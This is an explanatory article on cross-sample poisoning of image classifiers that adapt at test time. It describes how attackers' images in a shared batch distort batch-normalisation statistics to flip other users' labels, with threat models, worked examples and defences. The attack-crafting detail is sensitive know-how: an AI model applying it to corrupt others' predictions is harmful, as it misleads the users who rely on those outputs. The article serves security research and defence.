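# Cross-sample poisoning of models that adapt at test time

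## How a model adapts to its test batch

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods adjust a trained machine-learning model while people are using it, by learning from the unlabelled inputs it has to classify. Most of them work on a batch, a group of inputs that the model processes together, and make each prediction depend on the whole batch. This helps when the inputs look unlike the training data, but it also means that one person's input can change the answer another person gets. In cross-sample poisoning, an attacker crafts inputs to cause such changes.

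*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the first published attack of this kind. In one experiment, a classifier that recognizes 1,000 kinds of object adapts to a batch of 200 images. One is a user's photograph, somewhat degraded by fog or camera noise, for example, but not tampered with. Ten others come from an attacker who wants the model to give that photograph a particular wrong label. Wu and colleagues tried this on 375 batches, picking the photograph and the wrong label at random each time, and the model gave the chosen label in 373 of them. The setup favored the attacker, who knew the model's parameters, could see the rest of the batch and could set the pixels of the ten images freely, but did not alter the photograph. If the model had stayed fixed, those ten images could not have affected the photograph's label.

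Shared batches like this are a normal assumption in the field. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical setup as one online model that receives inputs from both ordinary users and an attacker and processes them in the same batch.

### Distribution shift and the corruption benchmarks

Test-time adaptation (TTA) exists because classifiers can lose much of their accuracy under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, correctly classifies 76.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs but only 18% of the artificially corrupted ones in the ImageNet-C benchmark.

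The kind of shift that matters most here is covariate shift. Write p(x) for the distribution of inputs and p(y | x) for the probability of each label y given an input x. Under covariate shift p(x) changes between training and use while p(y | x) stays the same. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of wildfire smoke, which casts an orange haze over everything. A car in that haze is still a car, but its pixels look like no car in the training set. (The mix of labels can shift too, for example when a disease becomes more common among the patients a clinic sees.)

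The same three benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, appear in nearly every experiment on cross-sample poisoning. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich created them in 2019 by corrupting the test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 × 32 pixel images in 10 and 100 classes, while ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include random noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, altered brightness and contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. The model trains only on clean images and is then tested on the corrupted ones.

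Wu and colleagues mostly use severity 3, the middle level, at which their test sets hold 150,000 images for each CIFAR benchmark and 75,000 for ImageNet-C. The corruptions are synthetic, and each test applies only one at a time. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that real shifts occur together and change over time, so results on these benchmarks give only limited evidence of how a deployed system will perform.

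### Batch normalisation

An image network turns a picture into many channels, each of which is a grid of numbers recording how strongly some feature (an edge, a patch of fur) appears at each position. Batch normalisation (BN) is a layer that puts every channel on a common scale before the next layer sees it. For a value z in a given channel it computes

z′ = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

Here μ is a mean and σ a standard deviation for that channel, while γ (a scale) and β (a shift) are parameters that the network learned in training. Implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. A network contains many such layers, for example 53 in the ResNet-50 that Wu and colleagues used in their experiments.

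During training, the layer computes μ and σ afresh for each batch, averaging over all the images in the batch and all the positions in the grid (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024, *MedBN*). It also keeps a running average of these values. Conventional practice is to freeze that average when training ends and use it for every later input. With these stored training statistics, an image's result depends only on that image.

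Stored statistics become inaccurate under distribution shift. Suppose a channel responds to sharp edges, and its values on clear training photographs had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Fog softens edges, so the channel's values on foggy test images have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 1.5 is a strong edge for a foggy image, but the stored statistics normalize it to (1.5 − 2) / 1 = −0.5, which represents a weaker edge than average. Batch statistics, the mean and variance over the current test batch, normalize it to (1.5 − 1) / 0.5 = +1, so the later layers receive values similar to those they were trained on.

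Test-time batch normalisation (TeBN) replaces the stored statistics with the batch statistics and changes nothing else. It needs no labels, training data or gradient computation, but it does need the other images in the batch, because the layer can't estimate the average for foggy images from a single photograph. Every image in the batch contributes to the μ and σ that the layer applies to every other image, which is the first way a stranger's input can affect how the model processes a user's.

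### Learning from the model's own confidence

TeBN leaves the learned parameters alone. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went a step further and trained some of them on the test data. With no labels to learn from, their method, TENT, uses the entropy of the model's predictions as its training signal. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

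where the sum runs over the classes c and p(c) is the probability the model assigns to each. With two classes, a prediction of 50/50 has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a prediction of 90/10 has an entropy of 0.33. Low entropy means a confident prediction.

Wang and colleagues found on CIFAR-100-C that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and that heavier corruption raised both the entropy and the classification loss. Lowering the entropy should therefore undo some of the damage, though a model can also become confident without becoming right. For a single image, the easiest way to lower the entropy is to put all the probability on whichever class already leads, which improves nothing. Wang and colleagues prevent this by optimising the predictions of a whole batch together, over parameters that all the images share. These shared parameters also create a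 security risk, because they give one user's input a second way to affect another user's predictions.

TENT updates only the γ and β of the normalisation layers, less than 1% of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues chose these because the rest of the network is the only record of the training data that remains, and large changes to it could make the model diverge. One round of adaptation, in the order that Wu and colleagues use, goes like this:

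1. A batch arrives. In their experiments it holds 200 images.
2. The model runs the batch forward and recomputes μ and σ at each BN layer in turn. The statistics at a late layer thus already depend on those at the earlier ones.
3. TENT averages the entropy of the predictions over the batch, works out how that average L would respond to a small change in each γ and β, and takes one step downhill: θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ. Here θ stands for all the γ and β together, and η is the step size, 0.001 by default.
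4. The updated model predicts labels for all 200 images.

The model then discards the batch statistics but keeps the new γ and β, so the next batch starts from them unless the operator resets the model.

Wang and colleagues' default version of TENT instead predicts before it updates, which avoids running the batch through the network a second time. A batch's update to γ and β then affects only later batches, while its statistics still affect its own predictions. An attacker can therefore use the update to reach only victims in later batches.

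Pseudo-label methods follow the same loop, but their loss in step 3 treats the model's own prediction as the true label. Hard pseudo-labelling, the plain version, takes the most probable class for each image and adjusts γ and β to make that class even more probable. Soft pseudo-labelling uses the full set of predicted probabilities as the target. Wu and colleagues also test a robust variant, whose loss is less sensitive to wrong labels, and a conjugate variant, which derives the target from the loss function used in the original training.

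All of these methods, including TENT, rely on the model's confident predictions being right more often than not. When they aren't, adaptation makes the model worse. Wang and colleagues tried to adapt a model trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and TENT raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Adapting to the test data usually lowers a model's error rate on corrupted images. The table gives the error rates that Wang and colleagues measured at severity 5, the highest level, with each method adapting to the test data before making its final predictions.

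| Method | What changes at test time | Error, CIFAR-10-C | Error, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model (no adaptation) | nothing | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| TeBN | batch statistics | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | batch statistics, γ and β | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| TENT | batch statistics, γ and β | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, TeBN alone accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 points by which TENT beats the unadapted model. When Wu and colleagues kept the parameter updates but restored the stored training statistics, every method lost its gain from adaptation. An operator who wants the benefit therefore cannot simply drop the batch statistics, even though they are the most direct link between the images in a batch.

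### Inductive and transductive prediction

Wu and colleagues use the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's distinction between inductive and transductive prediction to separate fixed classifiers from adapting ones. In inductive prediction, training produces one model with parameters θ, which classifies each input x separately as f(x; θ). In transductive prediction, the test inputs help determine the model. An adapting classifier computes f(x; θ*(B)), where B is the batch that contains x and θ*(B) denotes the parameters and statistics after adaptation to B.

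A user can therefore submit the same photograph in two different batches and get two different labels. This is expected behavior, because the operator chose to let each prediction depend on the rest of the batch so that the model could adapt to current conditions.

Some TTA methods keep each prediction independent of other users' inputs. MEMO, for example, makes several altered copies of one image and adjusts the model to make its combined prediction over the copies confident. The model is commonly reset to the source model before the next image, which prevents one user's input from affecting another's prediction. But Wu and colleagues note that methods of this type usually perform worse than batched ones, since one image provides much less information about the shift than 200 do.

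### Why people accept the dependence

Wu and colleagues measured six adaptation methods (TeBN, TENT and four kinds of pseudo-labelling) on images at corruption severity 3 with no attacker present. All six raised accuracy over the unadapted model by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, more than 10 on CIFAR-100-C and more than 12 on ImageNet-C. With TeBN, the model still misclassified about 11%, 35% and 48% of the images, respectively.

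The main alternative is to train the model in advance on deliberately damaged images. Wang and colleagues report that TENT also had a lower error rate than the best robust training method of the time, 44.0% against 50.2% over all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C. TENT also works on a downloaded model whose training data is no longer available, which is often the only kind of model an operator has.

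Adapting at test time takes extra memory and time. Niu and colleagues cite a case in which TENT used 5,165 MB of memory on a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) that needed 832 MB to run without adaptation. Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods on ImageNet-C under various time limits, and the method that won most often with unlimited time lost 211 of the 240 timed comparisons.

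By September 2026, when Niu and colleagues published their survey, researchers had developed TTA methods for tasks well beyond image classification. Vision remains the most mature area, but the survey also covers speech recognition in noisy surroundings, robots and self-driving cars in unfamiliar conditions, and medical images from a new scanner. According to the survey, adapting through normalisation layers takes little compute but needs representative batch statistics and a reasonably stable stream of inputs. Long-run stability is an open problem even without an attacker, because errors in the model's self-generated signals build up and can make it collapse.

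The risk that a stranger poses to other users depends on who shares the batch. Sreeram and colleagues motivate their timing tests with hypothetical uses: wildlife camera traps, a drone inspecting crops and a phone app that tags photographs. In each, the images could easily come from a single owner. An outsider has little opportunity to influence a camera trap that adapts to its own pictures, but a cloud service that pools queries from many customers lets each of them influence the model that answers the others.

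## Who the attacker is, and how this differs from adversarial examples

The attacker in cross-sample poisoning looks like any other user. They can't alter anyone else's input and have no access to the training data or process. They control only a small share of the batch, from 5 to 40 images out of 200 in Wu and colleagues' main experiments.

Wu and colleagues consider three goals. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give a chosen benign input a chosen wrong label, such as "van" for a user's photograph of an ambulance. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants to raise the error rate on all the benign inputs in the batch. In a stealthy targeted attack, the attacker wants to flip the chosen input's label while keeping accuracy on the other benign inputs close to normal, to avoid detection.

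### Changing the input and changing the model

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies that same input. Write f(x; θ) for the prediction that a model with parameters θ makes on x, and ℓ for the classification loss, which is large when the model gives the stated label little probability. If y is the true label, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

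maximise over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, usually 8/255 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker changes the input x, and the model's parameters θ stay fixed.

In a cross-sample attack, the batch consists of the malicious inputs M and the benign inputs R, and x is one of the benign ones. After adapting to the whole batch the model has parameters and statistics θ*(M ∪ R). For a targeted attack with wrong label t, the attacker solves

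minimise over M: ℓ(f(x; θ*(M ∪ R)), t)

Here x is exactly what the user submitted, and the attacker's images enter only through θ*. For the indiscriminate goal, the attacker instead maximises the total loss over all benign inputs, each with its true label.

If a model is fixed, users can rule out this sort of attack by making sure that nobody tampers with their image, though the model may still misclassify it. This protection fails if the model adapts at test time. A hospital could encrypt a scan all the way to the classifier and still receive an answer the attacker chose, if the scan shared a batch with the attacker's images.

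Robustness guarantees have the same problem. A guarantee for x typically ensures that f(x + δ; θ) gives the same label as f(x; θ) for every δ within the budget, but only for one particular θ. A cross-sample attack changes θ and leaves x alone. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, explain this by splitting a model's risk into natural risk, the chance that the model gets an unaltered input wrong, and boundary risk, the chance that it gets the unaltered input right but some small change would flip the answer. Adversarial examples exploit boundary risk and leave natural risk unchanged. When a model updates itself on a batch that contains malicious inputs, both can rise, and the rise in natural risk affects people whose inputs nobody altered. Models trained to resist adversarial examples do hold up better in Wu and colleagues'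 tests, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

Malicious inputs are also much less constrained than adversarial examples. An adversarial example has to keep its original class, which is why the attacker's changes are limited to a budget ε. If an attacker changes a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a model that answers "dog" is correct. The label of a malicious input in a batch doesn't matter to the attacker or anyone else, so the input can even look like noise. Its appearance matters only if the operator might inspect or filter inputs.

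### Adaptation as a defence

Several groups proposed test-time adaptation as a defence against adversarial examples before anyone showed that it could harm other people's inputs. They reasoned that an attacker who faces a fixed model can keep adjusting an image until the model gets it wrong. If the model updates itself after the attacker submits the image, the attacker has to design the image to fool a model that doesn't exist yet.

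One such defence was DENT, from some of the researchers who made TENT. It works much like TENT but always starts again from the original model. It reportedly added more than 20 points to accuracy on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, for models that already had adversarial training (training on adversarial examples).

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, found that nearly all of this gain came from weak testing. AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, was designed for fixed models. Under AutoAttack, DENT appeared to raise one adversarially trained model's accuracy from 57.3% to 80.1%. Chen and colleagues then crafted images that made the unadapted model confidently wrong and submitted them to DENT, and accuracy fell to 58.4%. Across the seven models they tried, DENT added less than 3 points of accuracy. RMC,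 a defence that retrains the model on the stored examples most similar to each new input, did far worse. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy fell from 94.2% under AutoAttack to 8.0% under an attack that took the adaptation into account.

Chen and colleagues did get one version of the idea to work. They repeated adversarial training from scratch after the attacker had submitted their images, using fresh random choices that the attacker couldn't predict. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.3% to 54.1%, but the method needs a full training run for each new set of test inputs.

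Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, reached a similar conclusion about nine defences, seven that clean up the input and two that adjust the model's internal computation. None was significantly better than a fixed model, and four weakened a model that was already robust. All nine needed more computation, from 2 to 518 times as much. The one that needed the most had a reported accuracy of 51.0% under attack, but only 3.7% when Croce and colleagues tested it.

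Both groups measured accuracy on the images that the attacker had altered. Chen and colleagues came closest to the cross-sample problem by letting the attacker hold back inputs and send them in the worst order, which broke DENT completely. So adaptation had turned out to do little for people whose inputs an attacker had altered. Wu and colleagues later showed that it also endangers everyone else in the batch.

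### Poisoning the training data

Cross-sample attacks are more similar to training-data poisoning than to adversarial examples. In training-data poisoning, the attacker inserts crafted examples into the data a model learns from, which can also make the model mislabel an input that nobody has altered. The objectives are nearly identical. If the training set replaces the batch in the second formula above, θ* becomes the result of training.

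A cross-sample attacker only has to submit queries, whereas a training-data poisoner needs a way into the training set, which a developer can block by getting data from a reliable source and keeping it secure. Test inputs carry no labels to falsify, so the cross-sample attacker can only manipulate the pixels. Poisoned training examples do nothing until someone trains a model on them, but malicious test inputs can change predictions in the batch they arrive in, and with TeBN they affect only that batch.

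Researchers disagree about whether poisoning is harder at test time or during training. Wu and colleagues think it is easier at test time, because operators are less likely to monitor test data than training data. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, argue that it is harder. Training goes over a poisoned example many times, but an adapting model usually takes a single step on each batch and changes only some of its parameters. Benign inputs in the same stream also affect the model, and an attacker who submits too many inputs risks detection.

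Both can be right because they concern different routes of attack. Damage through the parameter update has to build up in spite of all this, whereas an attack through the batch statistics only has to work once. That attack may need a large share of the batch, though. Near-certain success on CIFAR-10-C took 64 images out of 200, and Wu and colleagues concede that 32% is a strong assumption by the standards of training-data poisoning.

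### What the attacker has to know

Published attacks rest on very different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Besides DIA (the Distribution Invading Attack of Wu and colleagues), the main ones are TePA (Cong and colleagues), FCA (Rifat and colleagues), RTTDP (Su and colleagues), and the "sample-wise" attack in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026). An attacker with white-box access knows the model's current parameters, while one with grey-box access knows only the architecture and the parameters of the source model, which is the trained model before any adaptation.

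| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Sees other users' inputs? | Needs their true labels? | When the malicious inputs arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA, Wu and colleagues | White-box | Yes, the whole batch | Not for the targeted goal, but yes for the other two | In the victim's batch |
| TePA, Cong and colleagues | The TTA method and data similar to the training set, but neither architecture nor parameters | No | No | Before the victim's input, or scattered through the stream |
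| FCA, Rifat and colleagues | White-box, plus the TTA method | Yes | No | In the victim's batch |
| RTTDP, Su and colleagues | Grey-box, plus the model's answers to the attacker's own queries | No | No | During adaptation, mixed with other users' inputs |
| Sample-wise, Nguyen and Nguyen | Grey-box | No | No | In the victim's batch |

(Other tables in the literature sort these differently. Su and colleagues list TePA as a grey-box attack that happens before adaptation starts, although its attacker knows less than that and Cong and colleagues also tested it mid-stream. Nguyen and Nguyen list FCA as grey-box, but Rifat and colleagues assume an insider who supplies the current parameters.)

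Parameters matter because the attacker crafts images using the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which depends on the model's parameters. Su and colleagues object that an adapting model's parameters keep changing, on a server the attacker doesn't control. Attackers who can't see a model's parameters usually send many queries and estimate the gradient from the answers, but here every query changes the model. This objection is much weaker for TeBN, which never changes the learned parameters, so anyone who has the source model also has the current parameters. The operator may well have downloaded that source model from a public collection. The objection is also much weaker for any method whose operator resets the model after every batch.

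The attacker needs to see the other inputs to calculate exactly what their images will do to the averages, because θ* depends on R as well as M. The DIA attacker, perhaps helped by a malicious insider, runs 500 optimisation steps against the whole batch before the model processes it. Su and colleagues point out that a normal cloud service doesn't let customers see each other's queries. Wu and colleagues accept that this information would be hard to get, and suggest that an attacker could optimise against stand-in images from the internet. It also seems possible for an attacker to know the target image without knowing the other 189 benign images, for example if the target is a published photograph.

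Nguyen and Nguyen get around the problem with a trigger, a small patch or pattern that appears in the victim's input before it reaches the service, such as a sticker on an object that the victim's camera will photograph. The attacker never sees the resulting image, but the trigger changes the victim's input, so this threat differs somewhat from the other four.

The need for true labels is the oddest assumption of all. If an attacker had the correct label for every image in the batch, they would know more than the service they were attacking, which adapts without labels because it has none. Rifat and colleagues note that even an insider would see only the model's predictions, and they found that DIA becomes a weak indiscriminate attack when it has to use those instead. (A targeted attack is not affected, since the attacker picks the label t.)

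The attacker's options depend on timing. An attacker who relies on the batch statistics has to get images into the same batch as the victim's, which takes luck or volume. Suppose a service receives 1,000 images a second and processes them in batches of 200. An attacker who doesn't know when the victim will submit has to send about 50 images a second continuously to average ten per batch. Su and colleagues count every query towards the attacker's budget because heavy use by one account could easily set off an alert. Attacks through the parameter update are easier to time, since their effect carries over to later batches.

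The white-box results are best read as an upper bound on the danger. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which covers a related attack on devices that adapt a model jointly, uses white-box results this way.

### Who shares a batch with strangers

All of these attacks require one model to adapt to a mixture of different people's inputs. Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both cite Google Cloud's batch prediction service as evidence that processing inputs in batches is common. But a batch prediction job usually contains a single customer's data, and an outsider can add inputs only if that customer collects them from the public, as an online marketplace does when it classifies its sellers' photographs.

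The shared service that Nguyen and Nguyen describe, where many sources feed one adapting model, would expose its users more directly. Even apart from security, it's not obvious why an operator would build one for unrelated customers. If one customer sends foggy street scenes and another sends hospital scans, statistics averaged over both will suit neither. Pooling inputs makes sense when different customers' data come from the same conditions.

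Pooled sensors fit that description better. Traffic cameras along one road all see the same fog, which is a good reason to process their frames together. Someone who controlled one camera in 20 would supply 5% of every batch, the same share as ten images in 200. An attacker who could put objects in front of a camera might not need to control it, but a crafted pattern would then have to still work despite the effects of the lens, lighting and angle, which is much harder than setting pixel values directly.

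None of the papers on these five attacks documents a real incident. Their experiments use benchmark images, and Nguyen and Nguyen state that they did not target any deployed system. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack, because an operator without true labels cannot directly measure a drop in accuracy. Another possible reason for the lack of reports is that few services adapt to pooled inputs.

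## How malicious inputs distort the normalisation of other inputs

Under TeBN, an attacker's image can change the prediction for another user's image without changing any learned parameter. If the attacker's images have unusual values in some channel, they shift the batch mean and variance, which changes the BN layer's output for the victim's image. The next BN layer computes its own mean and variance from these altered values, so the distortion carries through the network and can change the predicted label. This happens in a single forward pass, so it affects the victim's prediction immediately, under TENT and the pseudo-label methods as well as under TeBN.

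### The effect of one malicious value

Wu and colleagues analyse a very small case, one BN layer followed by one linear layer. For an input with a single feature x in a batch B, the output is

f(x) = w · (x − μ(B)) / σ(B) + b

where w is a weight and b a constant. (They set the layer's own scale γ to 1 and its shift β to 0, which loses nothing because w and b can do the same job.) Suppose that one of the n values in the batch, m, belongs to the attacker. Since μ and σ both depend on m, f(x) does too:

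∂μ/∂m = 1/n

∂σ/∂m = (m − μ) / (nσ)

∂f/∂m = −(w / nσ) · [1 + (x − μ)(m − μ) / σ²]

(The final line of Wu and colleagues' own derivation has a minus sign inside the bracket. That is a slip, since the line before it leads to the plus sign used here.)

The 1 in the bracket is the effect through the mean. When the attacker raises m, the mean rises, and every other value in the batch drops by the same amount relative to it. The product in the bracket is the effect through the variance. If m is already above the mean, raising it increases σ, which moves every other normalized value closer to zero. This adds to the drop caused by the mean when the victim's value x is above the mean, and counteracts it when x is below. The two effects cancel if, for example, m is two standard deviations above the mean and x is half a standard deviation below it.

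The factor 1/n makes each value's influence small. In a batch of 200 with σ = 1, raising one value from the mean to 1 above it lowers f(x) by 0.005w. Moving ten values together has about ten times the effect, so the attacker's share of the batch should matter more than the number of malicious images. Experiments by Park and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C are consistent with this. When they kept the malicious share at about 20% and shrank the batch from 200 images to 16, the success rate of targeted attacks on TeBN stayed between 84% and 88%. With the batch fixed at 200, the rate rose from 22% with 10 malicious images to 42% with 20 and 84% with 40. A small batch therefore doesn't protect the model, since about three malicious images out of 16 were as effective as 40 out of 200.

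Real attackers control pixels and can't set m directly, but they can extend the same derivative back through the network to the input. Nguyen and Nguyen write it as a chain. The victim's loss depends on its normalized value, which depends on the mean and variance, which depend on the malicious image's features, which depend on its pixels. Multiplying the derivatives along this chain gives the direction in which to change each pixel. With stored training statistics, the derivatives through the mean and variance are zero.

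### A worked example

Suppose a batch of 200 values contains 190 benign values with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the attacker supplies the other 10 values, each equal to 10.

- The mean is (190 · 0 + 10 · 10) / 200 = 0.5.
- The average of the squares is (190 · 1 + 10 · 100) / 200 = 5.95.
- The variance is 5.95 − 0.5² = 5.70, so σ is about 2.39.

Suppose the victim's value is 0.4. Normalised with the statistics of the benign values alone, it would stay at 0.4. With the malicious values included, it becomes (0.4 − 0.5) / 2.39 = −0.04. If the classifier's rule is "positive means class A", the victim's label flips, although nobody altered the victim's image. Every other benign value between 0 and 0.5 also changes sign, which is about 36 of the 190 if the benign values follow a bell curve. A benign value of 2 keeps its sign but falls to 0.63.

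More generally, if the attacker supplies a share p of the batch and all the malicious values equal a, the mean is pa and the variance is (1 − p)(1 + pa²). The table shows how the victim's 0.4 changes with the number and size of the malicious values.

| Malicious values in a batch of 200 | Mean | σ | 0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 value of 10 | 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.29 |
| 1 value of 100 | 0.50 | 7.12 | −0.01 |
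| 10 values of 5 | 0.25 | 1.46 | 0.10 |
| 10 values of 10 | 0.50 | 2.39 | −0.04 |
| 10 values of 20 | 1.00 | 4.47 | −0.13 |
| 40 values of 3 | 0.60 | 1.50 | −0.13 |
| 40 values of 10 | 2.00 | 4.10 | −0.39 |

An attacker can compensate for small values by using more of them. Forty values of 3 shift the victim as far as ten values of 20, while increasing σ much less.

Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move a batch's mean as far as the attacker likes, so they replace the mean with a median. But the victim's normalised value can't move that far, because the standard deviation σ grows with the mean. As the malicious value a increases, every normalised benign value approaches −√(p / (1 − p)), where p is the malicious fraction of the batch. This limit is −0.23 for ten malicious values in 200 and −0.5 for forty.

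Very large malicious values make benign inputs hard to tell apart. With one malicious value of 100, two benign values that were 1 apart are 0.14 apart after normalisation. This would suit an attacker who wants to cause errors in general, but it's a crude way to get one particular wrong label.

### What limits the attacker in a real network

In a real network the attacker can't set a feature to an arbitrary value such as 10, because pixels have to lie between 0 and 1 and the network's fixed filters can only turn them into features within a certain range. A perturbation budget narrows that range further. On ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues needed about 16 malicious images out of 200 for a success rate near 100% when pixels could take any valid value, and about 32 when each pixel could change by at most 8/255.

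BN also limits the malicious values, because the layer normalises them with the same statistics. In the example, the ten values of 10 come out as 3.98. Ten equal values in a batch of 200 can't exceed √(190/10), or about 4.4, after normalisation, however large they were before it. The attacker therefore needs an image that produces unusual values repeatedly as it passes through the network, not just one extreme value at an early layer.

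The attacker can make up for these limits by using many channels at once, because the output is a weighted sum over the channels. The last BN layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels. Suppose the attacker shifts the mean of each by only 0.05 standard deviations, and all the weights have the same size |w|. The output moves by about 102|w| if every shift pushes it in the same direction, but typically by only about 2|w| if the directions are random. So a successful attack doesn't need anything as conspicuous as the values of 10 above.

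Larger images may help the attacker, since a malicious ImageNet-C image has 150,528 pixel values to adjust, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR image. This might partly explain why Wu and colleagues needed about four times as many malicious images on CIFAR-10-C as on ImageNet-C. But the two benchmarks also differ in the network used and the number of classes, so their results can't isolate the effect of image size.

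### From one layer to the next

At the first BN layer, the attacker distorts only the mean and variance used to normalise the victim's features, not the features themselves. From the second BN layer on, the incoming features are distorted too, both the victim's and those of the other benign images, which feed into that layer's mean and variance.

Later layers can undo part of the damage. Suppose a distorted mean lowers every image's value in some channel by 0.2. The next BN layer subtracts the batch mean again, so the 0.2 would vanish if there were only linear operations in between. But image networks usually set negative values to zero between layers, so a value of 1 drops to 0.8, while a value of 0.1 drops only to 0. Because the images have lost different amounts, subtracting one mean from all of them no longer repairs the error. Changes in σ also persist, because they differ between channels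 and so alter how much each channel contributes to the next layer.

Wu and colleagues compared the batch means and variances in all 53 BN layers with and without an attack. For each layer, they made histograms of these values and measured how far the attack had shifted them using the Wasserstein distance (the smallest average distance that values must move to turn one histogram into the other). The distance was small in most layers and jumped in the last few, above all at layer 52. One reason may be that no normalisation follows the last BN layer to correct a shift before the classifier uses the features. Because the shift is largest in the final layers, one of their defences goes back to stored statistics in those layers only.

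However, a histogram doesn't reflect every change. If one channel's mean rises from 1 to 2 while another's falls from 2 to 1, the histogram stays the same, but every image is normalised differently in both channels. The small distances in the early layers therefore don't prove that the attack didn't affect those layers.

Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in the images' features, using a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C. The malicious images' features resembled those of the benign images in the early layers but became clear outliers in deeper layers. Park and colleagues attribute the early resemblance to the attack adding only imperceptible noise, but that doesn't fit their setup, which let the attacker change pixels without a tight limit. It seems more likely that early layers respond to simple features, such as edges and colors, which even a strange image has in fairly ordinary amounts.

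### Does a deeper network make the attack easier?

Every BN layer that uses batch statistics is another place where the attacker's images can affect the victim's. Wu and colleagues therefore suggested at first that networks with more BN layers are easier to attack. The table gives the attack success rates for the three networks they compared on CIFAR-10-C, with TeBN and batches of 200.

| Network | BN layers | 10 malicious images | 20 malicious images | 40 malicious images |
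|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 16 | 41.7% | 60.1% | 79.1% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 25 | 16.3% | 46.0% | 93.7% |
| ResNet-26 | 28 | 25.9% | 55.5% | 92.8% |

Wu and colleagues hypothesised that models with more batch normalisation (BN) layers are more exposed to attack. VGG-19 was the hardest model to attack with 40 malicious images, as they predicted, but the easiest with 10. They therefore limited their claim to attacks with enough malicious images.

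The evidence for even the revised claim is weak. The three networks differ in width, in how their layers connect and in the number of BN layers, and no experiment varied that number alone. Later results from Nguyen and Nguyen suggest the opposite. Their attacker supplied half of every batch, which should be enough. With a wave pattern as the trigger, the success rate on CIFAR-10-C averaged 92% across five adaptation methods for a ResNet-32 but only 60% for the deeper ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100-C, the rates were 74% and 61%. On ImageNet-C, both networks were almost defenceless. Unlike Wu and colleagues' attacker, theirs optimises the images against the source model without seeing the victim's batch, and such images may transfer less well to a larger network. Still, the present evidence does not justify choosing a shallower network for safety.

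### Heavier corruption makes the attack easier

The severity of the corruption has a more consistent effect. Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate tends to rise with severity on all three benchmarks. On ImageNet-C, accuracy without an attack fell by nearly 30 points between severity 1 and severity 5. They attribute the higher success rate to the model's lower confidence in its predictions. This fits the worked example, where a value of 0.4 changed sign and a value of 2 did not. If the correct class is only slightly ahead, a small shift in the statistics can put another class ahead of it.

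Nguyen and Nguyen found the same trend. Their attack's success rate against TENT on CIFAR-100-C rose from 55% at severity 1 to 77% at severity 5. On CIFAR-10-C it rose only from 87% to 91%, since it was already high at severity 1.

The attack's success also depends on the type of corruption. With five malicious images per batch of 200 and TeBN on ImageNet-C, Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded in 48% of batches with altered brightness and in all batches with defocus blur. Each figure comes from only 25 batches, so small differences between corruptions mean little, but this one is large. Brightness is also the corruption that image networks handle best. Similarly, training on heavily altered copies of images, which helps a network classify corrupted ones, reduced the success rate of the five-image attack from 81% to 73% or 67%, depending on the training method. With ten malicious images, the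 attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time.

Operators turn on adaptation because their images are badly degraded, but an attacker needs fewer malicious inputs to succeed on such images.

### Normalisation that doesn't use the batch

Not every normalisation layer mixes inputs. *Training Faster by Separating Modes of Variation in Batch-normalized Models* (2018) points out that the common methods differ only in the set of values from which they compute the statistics. For an image network, the sets are:

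| Method | Values that share one mean and variance | Mixes inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, with batch statistics | One channel, at all positions, in all images of the batch | Yes |
| Layer normalisation | All channels and positions of one image | No |
| Instance normalisation | One channel of one image, at all positions | No |
| Group normalisation | A group of channels of one image, at all positions | No |

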